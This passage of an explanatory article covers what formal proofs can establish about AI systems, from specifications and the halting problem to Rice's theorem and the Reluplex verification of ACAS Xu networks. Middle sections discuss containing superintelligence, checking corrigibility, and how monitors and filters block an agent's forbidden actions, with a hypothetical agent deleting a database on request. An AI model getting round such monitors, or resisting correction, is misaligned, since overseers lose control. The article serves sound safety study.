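# What can and cannot be proved about the behaviour of complex AI systems

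## What a proof about a program's behaviour says

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to establish that a program, chip or other designed system has a stated property. It grew out of dissatisfaction with testing. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that a programmer's job included demonstrating convincingly that the program was correct. Engineers have since done this for a compiler and for the core of an operating system. AI systems are harder to verify. Researchers have proved theorems about small neural networks (programs that learn their behaviour from examples), decision-making software and idealised agents that exist only as mathematics. Nobody has proved that a large AI system will never cause harm, which is what people would most like to know. How close a proof could come to showing this depends on what a proof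 about a program includes and what it leaves out.

### Specification, model and steps

A formal proof about a program connects a specification to a model through a chain of steps, each small enough for a machine to check against the rules of logic. The specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the program should do. The model is a mathematical description of the program and whatever it runs on. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) defines verification in much the same way, as checking a specification against "a particular formal description of the system". Software that checks the steps is called a proof assistant, and well-known examples are Isabelle, Lean and Rocq.

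A program that returns the larger of two whole numbers is enough to show the idea:

```
max(a, b):
    if a >= b: return a
    else:      return b
```

A tester would run the program on a few pairs, such as (3, 5), (5, 3) and (−2, −2), and check the results. If each number takes up 32 bits, there are $2^{64}$ possible pairs, and a machine that tried a billion of them every second would need nearly 600 years. Dijkstra did the same calculation for a circuit at his university that multiplied 27-bit numbers and got more than 10,000 years. He observed that the circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but all of them had to be right because nobody could know in advance which ones it would perform. He concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none.

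Suppose the specification requires the result to be at least *a*, at least *b*, and equal to one of them. If *a* ≥ *b*, the program returns *a*, which meets all three conditions. Otherwise *b* is larger, and the program returns *b*, which also meets them. Every pair falls under one of these cases, including pairs that nobody will ever try. This two-line proof works because it uses the structure of the program, whereas a tester sees only inputs and outputs.

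The condition that the result equals *a* or *b* is easy to forget. Without it, a program that drops any minus signs and adds the two numbers would also satisfy the specification and could be proved "correct". *Getting Started with Dafny*, the University of Maryland's course notes for a programming language with a built-in verifier, shows a similar loose and exact specification for the smaller of two numbers.

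The proof's model of the machine can also be wrong. Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding half and repeating. Jon Bentley proved a version correct in his textbook *Programming Pearls* and then tested it. Both his version and the one in Java's standard library computed the middle position as (low + high) / 2. Bentley's reasoning held for integers without an upper limit, but the computer's integers stopped at $2^{31} - 1$, so the sum of two large positions could overflow and become negative. Bloch (2006), who had written the Java version, reported in *Extra, Extra* that the bug went unnoticed in Bentley's program for two decades. It occurs only on lists of about a billion entries or more. In 1970, Dijkstra had already recommended stating at the start which properties of the machine's arithmetic a proof relies on.

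Proofs about neural networks have a similar problem. Verifiers usually model a network as computing with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds. With rounding, the order of additions matters. For example, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ is 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction is done first. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents networks with hidden behaviour that such differences trigger. These networks fooled every verifier tested in the paper.

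### The trusted base

A proof means what it seems to mean only if its specification, models and proof checker are right. Together, these are called its trusted base. The operating-system kernel seL4, about 10,000 lines of C code, has one of the most thorough proofs of any working program. *What the Proofs Assume* lists what seL4's developers take on trust, including that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on one type of processor and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, that the hardware works correctly, that the logic is consistent and that the proof checker is correct. The developers regard the logic and the proof checker as very unlikely to fail.

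seL4's developers know of no case in more than 15 years of testing and use where the verified code departed from its specification. Over the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified code and in their assumptions about hardware and compilers. They still run hundreds of tests on every change, partly to check whether the specification describes what they meant. No proof can rule out every failure. Gerwin Klein, who led the verification, told MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, that a fully verified system could still fail because a part wore out or someone destroyed the hardware.

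AI makes proofs much easier to produce, but they still depend on a trusted base. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents wrote 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of verified Rust for programs that check the answers of other programs. The trusted base still includes the core of Isabelle, compilers, the code that reads the input and the code that turns a result into a printed verdict.

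### Local and global properties, sound and complete verifiers

"Returns the larger number" is a behavioural (or semantic) property because it depends only on the program's outputs for given inputs, not on how its code is written. "Has four lines" is not behavioural because it describes the code. "Returns the larger number" is also a global property, since it covers every input the program could receive, whereas a local property covers only a limited region of inputs.

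For a neural network that sorts inputs into classes, a typical local property is that every image very close to one particular photograph of a stop sign gets the same label as the photograph. The global counterpart is that any two images that close to each other get the same label. No useful classifier can fully satisfy this, because some near-identical inputs must fall on opposite sides of a boundary between classes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the labels to agree only when the network is confident about both inputs. Even this takes a lot of computation to prove, because the verifier has to compare two runs of the network over all pairs of inputs. Tools for local properties can handle networks with thousands of neurons, the basic computing units. The best earlier tool for the global property managed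 15, and Athavale and colleagues reached 500. The networks behind current chatbots are far larger.

A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a system has a property. It may return "proved", return a counterexample, or stop without a result. A sound verifier never returns "proved" when the property is false. A complete verifier, given enough time, always returns either "proved" or a counterexample. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) defines completeness the same way.

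A toy network from Athavale and colleagues shows how a verifier can be sound without being complete. The network takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs their sum, plus the amount by which the first exceeds the second, if it does. The output never goes above 2. A common method of bounding networks replaces the bend in this function, which occurs where the two numbers are equal, with a straight-edged region that contains it, and concludes only that the output lies between 0 and 3. A verifier that relied on this method alone would be sound, but it could not prove the true statement that the output always stays below 2.5. A complete verifier could treat the case where the first number is larger separately from the case where it is not. Neither case contains a bend, so the bound comes out at exactly 2. However, every neuron with such a bend may double the number of cases, so a network with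 500 of them could need up to $2^{500}$.

### Undecidable, intractable and NP-complete

This kind of growth makes a question intractable, meaning that it can be answered in principle but would take more time or memory than is practical. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) illustrates this with a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule specifies positions for three switches and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its specified position. The question is whether any setting of the switches satisfies all the rules at once. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings. Each additional switch doubles that number, and a few hundred switches have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe.

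This puzzle is called 3-SAT, and it is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, as a setting of the switches can. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would yield fast methods for every other problem in the class. "Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows whether a fast method for 3-SAT exists, and this is the P versus NP question.

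Many researchers had made a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow recounted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. The refutation changed little in practice. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes any input that could fit in a computer. NP-completeness also concerns only the worst cases, so a particular instance, even a large one, can be easy.

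Undecidability is a stricter barrier. A question is undecidable when no single algorithm can answer it correctly in every case, however long it runs. Rice's theorem shows that every question about the behaviour of arbitrary programs is undecidable, unless the answer is the same for all programs. This rules out a universal method, but it is still possible to prove things about some particular programs, as in the two-line proof about the larger of two numbers.

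### How a proof can disappoint

People who want a proof may find none, find one that nobody can follow, or find one that proves something weaker than they wanted.

The lack of a proof today is weak evidence that none exists. When the Dafny verifier rejects a program, according to the Dafny developers' guide, either the code and its specification disagree or the verifier is not capable enough to prove that they agree, and it can be difficult to tell which. Checking a finished proof is easy by comparison. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that if P equalled NP, finding a proof would also be easy for any theorem whose formal proof was not too long. He added that he had not imagined that AI models would find proofs on their own within five years.

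A machine-checked proof establishes that its theorem is true even if nobody can follow it. 许 reported that Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two originators of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, found the first version of OpenAI's refutation completely unreadable. The team prepared a clearer rewrite before publication. A person can also check every line of a proof without understanding it. Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that as a student he worked through every step of a difficult manuscript but had no answer when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it. This matters for safety proofs because an engineer who does not know why a property holds can hardly guess whether it will still hold after the next change to the system.

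A theorem that is too weak is the easiest problem to overlook, because the checker still reports success. The University of Maryland's *Dafny Basics* quotes a student who was asked in an exam for a program that takes a list and returns a sorted list. The student wrote one that always returns 1, 2, 3, which satisfies the request as worded. AI models make subtler mistakes of this kind. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well models write specifications, one task called for pairs of numbers with no common factor greater than 1. The specification from gpt5.3-codex required only that the two numbers not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. A faulty program could then pass formal verification. Reading the specification more carefully helps only to a degree, because formal statements are hard to read. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) proposes that AI agents deliver, along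 with each proof, a restatement of the theorem in simpler vocabulary for a person to review.

### "Always picks the best choice"

One family of weak theorems concerns agents, systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals. The theorem says that the agent always picks the best choice. Written out, it says that the chosen action $a^*$ satisfies

$$a^* \in \arg\max_{a \in A} \; \sum_{\omega \in \Omega_T} P(\omega \mid a, e)\, U(\omega)$$

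Here $A$ is the set of actions the agent considers, $e$ is the evidence it has so far, and $\Omega_T$ is the set of possible courses of events up to a time horizon $T$. The function $P$ gives the agent's probability for each course of events if it takes action $a$, and the utility function $U$ scores how good that course would be. The sum is the action's expected utility, and "arg max" selects the actions with the highest expected utility.

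Suppose a delivery agent can take a short route over an old bridge or a longer route that avoids it. It scores a quick delivery at 10, a slow one at 6 and a collapse of the bridge at −100. If it gives a collapse a probability of 0.01, the short route has an expected utility of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, and the agent takes the bridge. If it gives a collapse a probability of 0.1, the expected utility is −1, and the agent takes the longer route. The theorem holds in both cases and does not depend on the bridge's actual condition. Dennis and colleagues, who verify agents using a logical operator for belief, acknowledge that their guarantees are about "the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects".

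Besides the beliefs, the formula does not specify the options, the utility function, the time horizon or whether the search for the maximum is complete. Each of the later cases depends on one or more of these, or on a proof that is unobtainable, unreadable or too weak.

The set $A$ contains only the actions somebody put in it. Telephoning the bridge's owner might be better than either route, but it is not considered unless it is on the list. The utility function is even less constrained. If it scores only delivery times, a collapse counts only as a late delivery. If it can be any function, the theorem is empty, because any behaviour maximises a function that gives 1 to that behaviour and 0 to everything else. The calculation can also miss damage that happens after its horizon. If it ends with the delivery, it leaves out the chance that a heavy load may crack the bridge today and cause it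 to collapse next month.

Even with only 50 steps and two alternatives at each step, there are about a million billion possible plans to search. An agent that runs out of time returns the best plan it examined, so the theorem is true of that agent only if $A$ is restricted to the plans it examined.

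## A safety checker for every program

No safety checker can be sound, complete and guaranteed to finish on every program, even if harm is precisely defined. Such a checker would take the text of any program and report whether that program will ever do harm, so a company could run it on every new AI system before release. The proof that it cannot exist is short and relies on Alan Turing's result from the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop.

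### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. The answer is often obvious, but no single program can get it right in every case.

Suppose someone had written such a program, `halts(p, x)`. It always finishes, and it returns true if program *p* stops on input *x* and false if it does not. The text of a program is also data, so a program can take its own text as input, just as a word counter can count the words in its own source code. A programmer could then write this:

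```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p): loop forever
    else:           stop
```

When `contrary` runs on its own text, it calls `halts(contrary, contrary)`, which returns true or false. If `halts` returns true, `contrary` loops forever, and if it returns false, `contrary` stops at once. The answer is wrong in both cases. But `halts` was supposed to be right in every case, so it cannot exist. The argument does not depend on how `halts` works inside, so it applies to a neural network as well as to hand-written code.

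If a program stops, running it for long enough will confirm that. But no procedure can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it never stops. If one could, a computer could alternate between running the program and running that procedure. One of the two would always finish and show whether the program stops. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

### From harm to halting

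Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, showed how a harm checker would solve the halting problem. Take any program *t* and any input *x*, and write a new program around them:

```
halt_then_harm(t, x):
    run t on x, sealed off from the outside world
    do harm
```

The sealed-off run cannot hurt anyone, so the new program does harm exactly when *t* stops on *x*. Checking the new program for harm would therefore reveal whether *t* stops on *x*. Since *t* could be any program and *x* any input, we could use the harm checker to build `halts`, which cannot exist. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction.

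A very small program can defeat a checker. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper who must decide which programs may run, under the rule that none may ever open a certain safe. One program checks each even number from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which was still unresolved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, is that no such number exists. To determine whether this program is safe, the gatekeeper would have to settle the conjecture. The program passed all the tests, which ran for up to a million steps.

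In the safe example, a gatekeeper who watches long enough will catch every violation but cannot clear every program that obeys the rule. Pérez-Acle proves that some other rules are even harder to check. If every customer must eventually get an answer, no procedure can confirm every violation either, because a customer who has waited a year may still get an answer tomorrow.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Rice generalised Turing's result in 1953. To state his theorem exactly, number all programs and write $\varphi_x$ for the function that program number $x$ computes. This function gives the program's output for each input on which the program stops, and it is undefined for the rest. Let $P$ be a set of such functions that contains at least one of them but not all. Then

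$$\{\,x \in \mathbb{N} : \varphi_x \in P\,\} \quad \text{is undecidable.}$$

In other words, no algorithm can take any program and always determine correctly whether the function it computes belongs to $P$.

The proof is another reduction. Suppose the function that is undefined on every input lies outside $P$. (If it lies inside, the same argument works for the functions outside $P$.) Some program *q* computes a function in $P$. Given any *t* and *x*, we can build a program that takes an input *y*, runs *t* on *x*, throws away the result and then runs *q* on *y*. If *t* stops on *x*, the new program computes the same function as *q*, which is in $P$. If *t* runs forever, the new program never returns anything, so its function is outside $P$. An algorithm that decides membership in $P$ would therefore solve the halting problem.

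Rice's theorem covers only what a program computes. Alfonseca and colleagues apply it too broadly, to "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the counterexample of having at most 100 states. Some machines have this property and others don't, but anyone can check it by counting the states. Harm does not fit the theorem perfectly either, because two programs can return the same outputs even though one of them opens the safe while it runs. The theorem applies to harm only if a program's actions count as part of its output. The reduction from harm to halting avoids this complication.

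Both results concern a method that must work for all programs. For a single program and a yes-or-no question, a correct "checker" always exists, since either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" will be right, and the difficulty is finding out which.

### What follows for AI systems

In a 2021 journal paper, Alfonseca and colleagues examined whether people could contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds. They call a superintelligence containable if some control strategy stops it whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Their theorem covers all programs and all inputs. To apply it to one machine, they assume that the machine can simulate any Turing machine, that its input can be arbitrarily complex, and that its language includes an instruction that harms humans.

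These assumptions are not quite enough. A programming-language interpreter without access to files or networks can simulate any Turing machine, but it harms nobody whatever its input. The question about one fixed machine is undecidable only if there are inputs that make the machine run *t* on *x* and then do harm if *t* stops. A machine that obeys every request would meet this condition, but one that never carries out such requests would not. The definition of containment also requires that harmless actions go ahead, so the theorem does not rule out a cautious strategy that blocks some of them along with the harmful ones.

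Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider an AI system *A* that judges programs and may answer "don't know". They call *A* accurate if its other answers are never wrong. They construct a program, similar to `contrary`, that runs *A* to check whether the program itself always stops, then loops forever if *A* answers yes and stops otherwise. An accurate *A* cannot answer yes, because the program would then loop forever. So the program stops, and anyone who assumes that *A* is accurate can prove it, although *A* itself can never give that answer. Each accurate *A* has a different program of this kind. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to programs that enter harmful states, provided that *A* always finishes and never enters such states itself.

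They conclude that an accurate and trusted AI system cannot match humans on every problem. The contrast with humans is less sharp than it sounds, because a second AI system that assumed *A* to be accurate could write the same proof, and a person asked about a program that waits for that person's verdict could not give a correct one either. The result still matters for plans to have AI systems check other AI systems, because if a program can consult its own checker, the checker must leave some harmless programs unapproved.

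Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, studies corrigibility, which means that an agent stays open to correction and shutdown. Nayebi proves that, when there is no time limit, it is undecidable whether an arbitrary agent in an arbitrary environment has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. In the proof, the agent runs an arbitrary program and misbehaves if the program stops, while the environment does nothing. Nayebi's practical concern is that an attacker may have rewritten the agent, so a checker cannot rely on its original design.

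The question becomes decidable when the number of steps is limited, and Nayebi claims that a randomised algorithm can then answer it quickly. The algorithm runs the agent many times and classifies it as safe if the estimated rate of misbehaviour is below one quarter. But safety is defined as zero probability of misbehaviour, so the algorithm would wrongly pass an agent that misbehaves once in a thousand runs.

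More runs would not solve this in general, because sampling can rule out frequent failures but not rare ones. For example, an agent could set each switch in the 3-SAT puzzle by tossing a coin, and misbehave if the result satisfies all the rules. This agent is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. If there are 100 switches and only one solution, it misbehaves once in $2^{100}$ runs on average. A fast and reliable check for such agents would also give a fast method for solving 3-SAT, and nobody knows whether such a method exists.

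*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) concerns single interactions rather than whole programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of an interaction's record is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan shows that, for any sound theory whose proofs a computer can list, there is some size *n* for which the theory never proves a statement of the form "this record complies with the policy and has complexity above *n*". If it did, a short program could search for the proof and print the record, so the record's complexity could not be above *n*.

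Hasan is wrong to infer that no verifier can certify all complex records that comply with a policy. The statement that cannot be proved is that a record is complex, and a verifier can certify compliance without proving that. Suppose the policy is that a car must stay below 50 km/h, and the record contains the car's speed and a million random digits of sensor noise. The record is very complex, but the verifier only has to read the speed.

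### Designing systems that can be verified

A common reply to all these results is that nobody needs to verify arbitrary programs, because engineers can design systems with verification in mind. This is logically correct. The developers of the seL4 kernel proved their code correct without a method for all programs. A sound verifier that rejects some safe programs is still useful if programmers can rewrite what it rejects. Pérez-Acle similarly argues that the gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program the rules require admitting and excludes every forbidden one. The list can include or omit the remaining harmless programs. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs and some self-referential ones, Pérez-Acle found that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs and is not typical.

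Alfonseca and colleagues reject this reply for superintelligence. They argue that formal verification works only for very restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any computation and would take the state of the world as its input. The point about the language is weak, because people can write verifiable programs in such a language even though it also allows unverifiable ones. The verified seL4 kernel, for example, is written largely in C, which is just as expressive. The point about the world is stronger, because a proof about an AI system's effects needs a model of whatever it affects.

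AI has also become good at predicting whether ordinary programs will stop. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tested leading language models on the termination tasks of SV-COMP, a competition for verification software. The models' predictions were nearly as accurate as those of specialised tools, but the models had much more trouble producing valid proofs and did worse on longer programs. A prediction without a proof is useful to a programmer but doesn't guarantee that the program will stop.

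Neural networks are harder to design for verification because training sets their parameters, so no programmer has an argument for why those parameters are right. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that alignment, defined as always producing approved outputs, is undecidable for arbitrary AI models. They propose building systems from parts that provably have the desired property, and they want every system to stop after a limited number of steps. One of their designs adds a judge, a program that examines each output. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless default.

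It is then easy to prove that the judge approved every output, even if nobody understands the network. But this guarantees that the outputs are safe only if the judge never approves a dangerous one. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

They also write that once a system is sure to halt, its other properties become decidable. This is true only if the size of the inputs is also limited. For example, a program could take a number *n*, run *t* on *x* for *n* steps, and misbehave if *t* has stopped by then. The program halts for every *n*, but it misbehaves for some *n* if and only if *t* stops on *x*. Checking such programs for all *n* would therefore solve the halting problem.

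Good design does not help someone who receives code from a stranger, or who has to check an agent after an attack. The recipient can instead refuse to run any code that comes without a proof of safety. This avoids undecidability because the supplier has to find the proof, and checking it is easy. The recipient will reject some harmless programs whose suppliers could not find a proof.

### Does every true safety property have a proof?

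Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who argues alongside the physicist Max Tegmark for provably safe AI, has given a bolder reply, wrongly claiming that Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a formal proof of any safety property that a system really has. Despite the theorem, engineers could face a safe system whose safety has no proof.

Kurt Gödel proved the completeness theorem in 1929: if a statement is true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms, then it can be proved from those axioms. (Logicians call such a structure a "model" of the axioms, which is different from a model of a system.) When engineers ask whether a program will ever halt, they mean after some ordinary number of steps, such as 1, 2 or 3. The usual axioms of arithmetic, known as Peano arithmetic, are true of the ordinary numbers, but they are also true in structures with extra "numbers" larger than all the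 ordinary ones. A program that never halts in reality may "halt" in one of these structures, after an extra number of steps. The statement that it never halts is then not true in every structure, so the completeness theorem does not provide a proof of it.

The halting problem shows that a theory has such gaps if it proves no falsehoods and a computer can list its proofs. Suppose such a theory could prove every true statement of the form "program *p* never halts on input *x*". A computer could then determine whether *p* halts on *x* by running *p* while searching through the theory's proofs. Either *p* would halt or the computer would find a proof that it never does. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so the theory must fail to prove some of these true statements. This is a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which is compatible with his completeness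 theorem.

One example is a program that searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic for a proof that 0 = 1 and opens the safe if it finds one. Mathematicians are confident that it never will. But if Peano arithmetic is free of contradictions, it cannot prove that this program is safe, because that would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel showed is impossible. Standard set theory is stronger and does prove it, but has the same limitation for a similar program that searches proofs in set theory. One can also add the missing statement as an axiom, but then the axiom becomes part of the trusted base. Pérez-Acle shows that the missed programs need not be enormous, since any sound set of rules that takes up *n* bits misses a safe program of about *n* bits.

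Omohundro also makes a more modest argument, which still stands. If engineers have good reasons to believe their design is safe, they should be able to turn those reasons into a formal proof. This is plausible for most software, and programs whose safety cannot be settled by any proof in a given formal theory tend to be contrived. But this is a claim about engineering that does not follow from Gödel's theorem, and it helps only when the builders have such reasons.

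### Finite machines

Real computers have finite memory, which removes the undecidability. A computer with *M* bits of memory has at most $2^M$ possible states. If it runs for more than $2^M$ steps without outside input or randomness, it must return to an earlier state, and it then loops forever. In principle, one could find out whether it halts by running it for that long. This is impractical because even one megabit of memory allows $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ states.

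The same is true of language models. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, notes that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to deployed models with a fixed context window (the amount of text they can take in at once) and limited numerical precision. For them the obstacle is computational cost. Suppose that a model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the pieces of text it works with, and that its context holds 1,000 of them. The number of full-length inputs is

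$$50{,}000^{1{,}000} \approx 10^{4699}.$$

A machine that had tested a billion billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than $10^{36}$. A context of a million tokens would allow about $10^{4{,}700{,}000}$ possible inputs.

This number makes it impossible to test every input, but a proof may still be possible. That depends on whether a trained network has any structure that a proof could use, as the two-line proof about the larger of two numbers did. No method is likely to be fast for every network, because verifying even simple properties of simple networks is NP-complete.

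A time limit does not make a fast universal checker possible either. Panigrahy and Sharan describe a program that runs an accurate checker to determine whether the program itself will still be running after *T* steps, and stops as soon as the checker returns yes. If the checker returned yes in far fewer than *T* steps, the program would stop before the limit, making the answer false. The checker must therefore abstain or take almost *T* steps, which is about as long as running the program. Yet anyone who assumes that the checker is accurate can prove in a few lines that the program will still be running after *T* steps.

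Undecidability also returns if a proof has to cover finite machines of every size. Gumbau Mezquita makes this objection to Melo and colleagues, using a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. The complete run of a program that halts can be written as a finite table, with one row for each step. A logical formula can express that a table is not a correct record of such a run. This formula is true of all finite tables exactly when the program never halts, so no algorithm can determine, for every formula, whether it is true of all finite structures. This problem is co-RE-complete, so a search through finite structures can confirm that a formula fails, but no procedure can confirm every formula that holds.

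This result concerns a stronger requirement than a company needs for checking one system on one type of machine. It is more relevant to a system that may move to ever larger machines or rewrite itself. Even then, it rules out only a general method, and a particular property may still have a proof that works for all sizes.

### Agents with tools and memory

A language model on its own takes in a limited amount of text and, if its developers set a maximum length, returns a limited amount. An agent runs the model in a loop, in which other software passes the model's output to tools, such as a file system or a program that runs code, and feeds the results back to the model. Even if the context window holds only 1,000 tokens, the agent can store the rest of its work in files. According to *SoK* (2025), a paper on the security of AI agents, such loops can carry out any computation if they have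 external memory and recursive tool use. Predicting an agent's final state on an arbitrary input is then equivalent to the halting problem.

With such an agent, nobody has to write `halt_then_harm` as a program. A user can ask the agent to run a script and delete the customer database when the script finishes. If the agent complies, it deletes the database if and only if the script halts. So for this one agent, no algorithm can determine for every request whether it leads to a deletion. The argument about superintelligence lacked a fixed system like this one that acts on such inputs. The result assumes that the agent has unlimited memory and does as it is told. A real agent with a one-terabyte disk has finitely many possible states, but the disk alone has about $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$.

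Melo and colleagues point out that their guarantees for a single output may not hold for an agent, because the agent runs the model in a loop that may never halt, even if the model always does. They suggest a counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps. This ensures that the agent stops, but there are still far too many possible runs to check one by one.

A problem can be undecidable and still be easy in nearly all the cases that occur, so *SoK* goes too far when it concludes that undecidability makes it impossible to quantify an agent's risk in advance. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, study filters for a language model that could produce any text. They prove that a perfect filter exists only if some algorithm can decide which texts break the policy, and that otherwise every filter makes infinitely many mistakes. But they stress that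 this sets no minimum for the average error. A filter could make infinitely many mistakes and still almost never be wrong about a text that a user sees.

Tools also make one kind of control easier, because other software can hold back an agent's command and inspect it before it reaches the database. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor in this position can block every forbidden action and no others, provided an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions break the rules. The monitor only has to recognise the command to delete the database when it comes, not predict whether the script will ever finish.

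Some rules do not fit this scheme. For example, a rule might require a program's published report to be the same whatever secret data it holds. Finding a violation requires comparing runs with different secrets, but a monitor observes only one run. A general rule against harm is even harder to enforce, because the same delete command might remove a spare copy or a hospital's only record of a patient's allergies. To tell these apart, the monitor needs a world model that includes what the file is for and who depends on it.

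## Proving properties of a collision-avoidance neural network

Verifying a small neural network means checking finitely many cases, so undecidability is not an obstacle, but the checking can take an enormous amount of computation. The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype used 45 small networks to advise an aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, came near. Researchers have proved many properties of these networks' outputs. They have also found encounters in which an aircraft that follows the networks' advice collides with the intruder.

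### The networks

ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the advice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The designers trained one network for each combination of nine values of that time and five possible previous advisories.

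Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and produces five scores, one for each piece of advice the system can give. The options are "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

Between the inputs and the scores lie 300 neurons in six layers. Each neuron adds up the values from the previous layer, multiplied by weights that training has set, and adds a constant. It then applies a function called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

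$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$$

A neuron is "on" if its sum is positive, in which case it outputs the sum unchanged. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs 0.

### Splitting neurons into on and off

Once a verifier has fixed every neuron as on or off, the network reduces to a linear formula. The verifier can then use the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, to check efficiently whether any input satisfies a list of linear inequalities and violates the property. If no on-off pattern allows a violation, the property holds for every input. But 300 neurons have $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $10^{90}$, which is too many to check one by one.

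Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, extends the simplex method so that it rarely has to split a neuron into its two cases. In their small example, a network has one input $x$ and two neurons, and its output is ReLU($x$) + ReLU($-x$). The question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. Trying every combination of the two neurons' cases would mean solving four linear problems.

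Reluplex starts with all values at 0. The output must be at least 0.5, so Reluplex sets it to 0.5 and also sets the first neuron's output to 0.5 to keep the sum correct. That neuron's input is still 0, which contradicts the definition of a ReLU, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. This forces $x$ to be 0.5. The second neuron then receives −0.5 and outputs 0, as the definition requires. All the conditions now hold, so Reluplex has found a solution without splitting any ReLU into cases.

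On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex split a neuron only after repairing it five times in this way. It also tracked the lowest and highest possible values of each neuron's input. In the small example, if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, the second neuron never receives a positive input, so Reluplex can treat it as off from the start. After Reluplex had split about 10% of the neurons in an ACAS Xu network, these bounds were often enough to determine whether each remaining neuron was on or off.

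### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. With distance $\rho$ in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, it covers all inputs with

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad |\theta| \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960,$$

where $\theta$ is the direction of the intruder and $\psi$ its heading, both relative to the aircraft's own heading. The property requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied, in about eight hours altogether.

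Property 7 covers a much larger region. It requires that one particular network, which handles intruders with a large vertical separation, never advise a strong turn, whatever the positions, headings and speeds. Reluplex ran out of time on this property and on four of the 45 networks for property 1, which limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow. The proofs for the other 41 networks took about 110 hours.

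Some properties were false. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which one network contradicted the original table, confirming a discrepancy that simulations had also shown. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed for 35 of 36 networks, but it was stricter than the designers needed. Katz and colleagues judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice.

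On eight simpler questions with a limit of four hours each, the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each. But Reluplex gained some of its speed by rounding numbers. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error and acknowledged that monitoring it did not guarantee soundness.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

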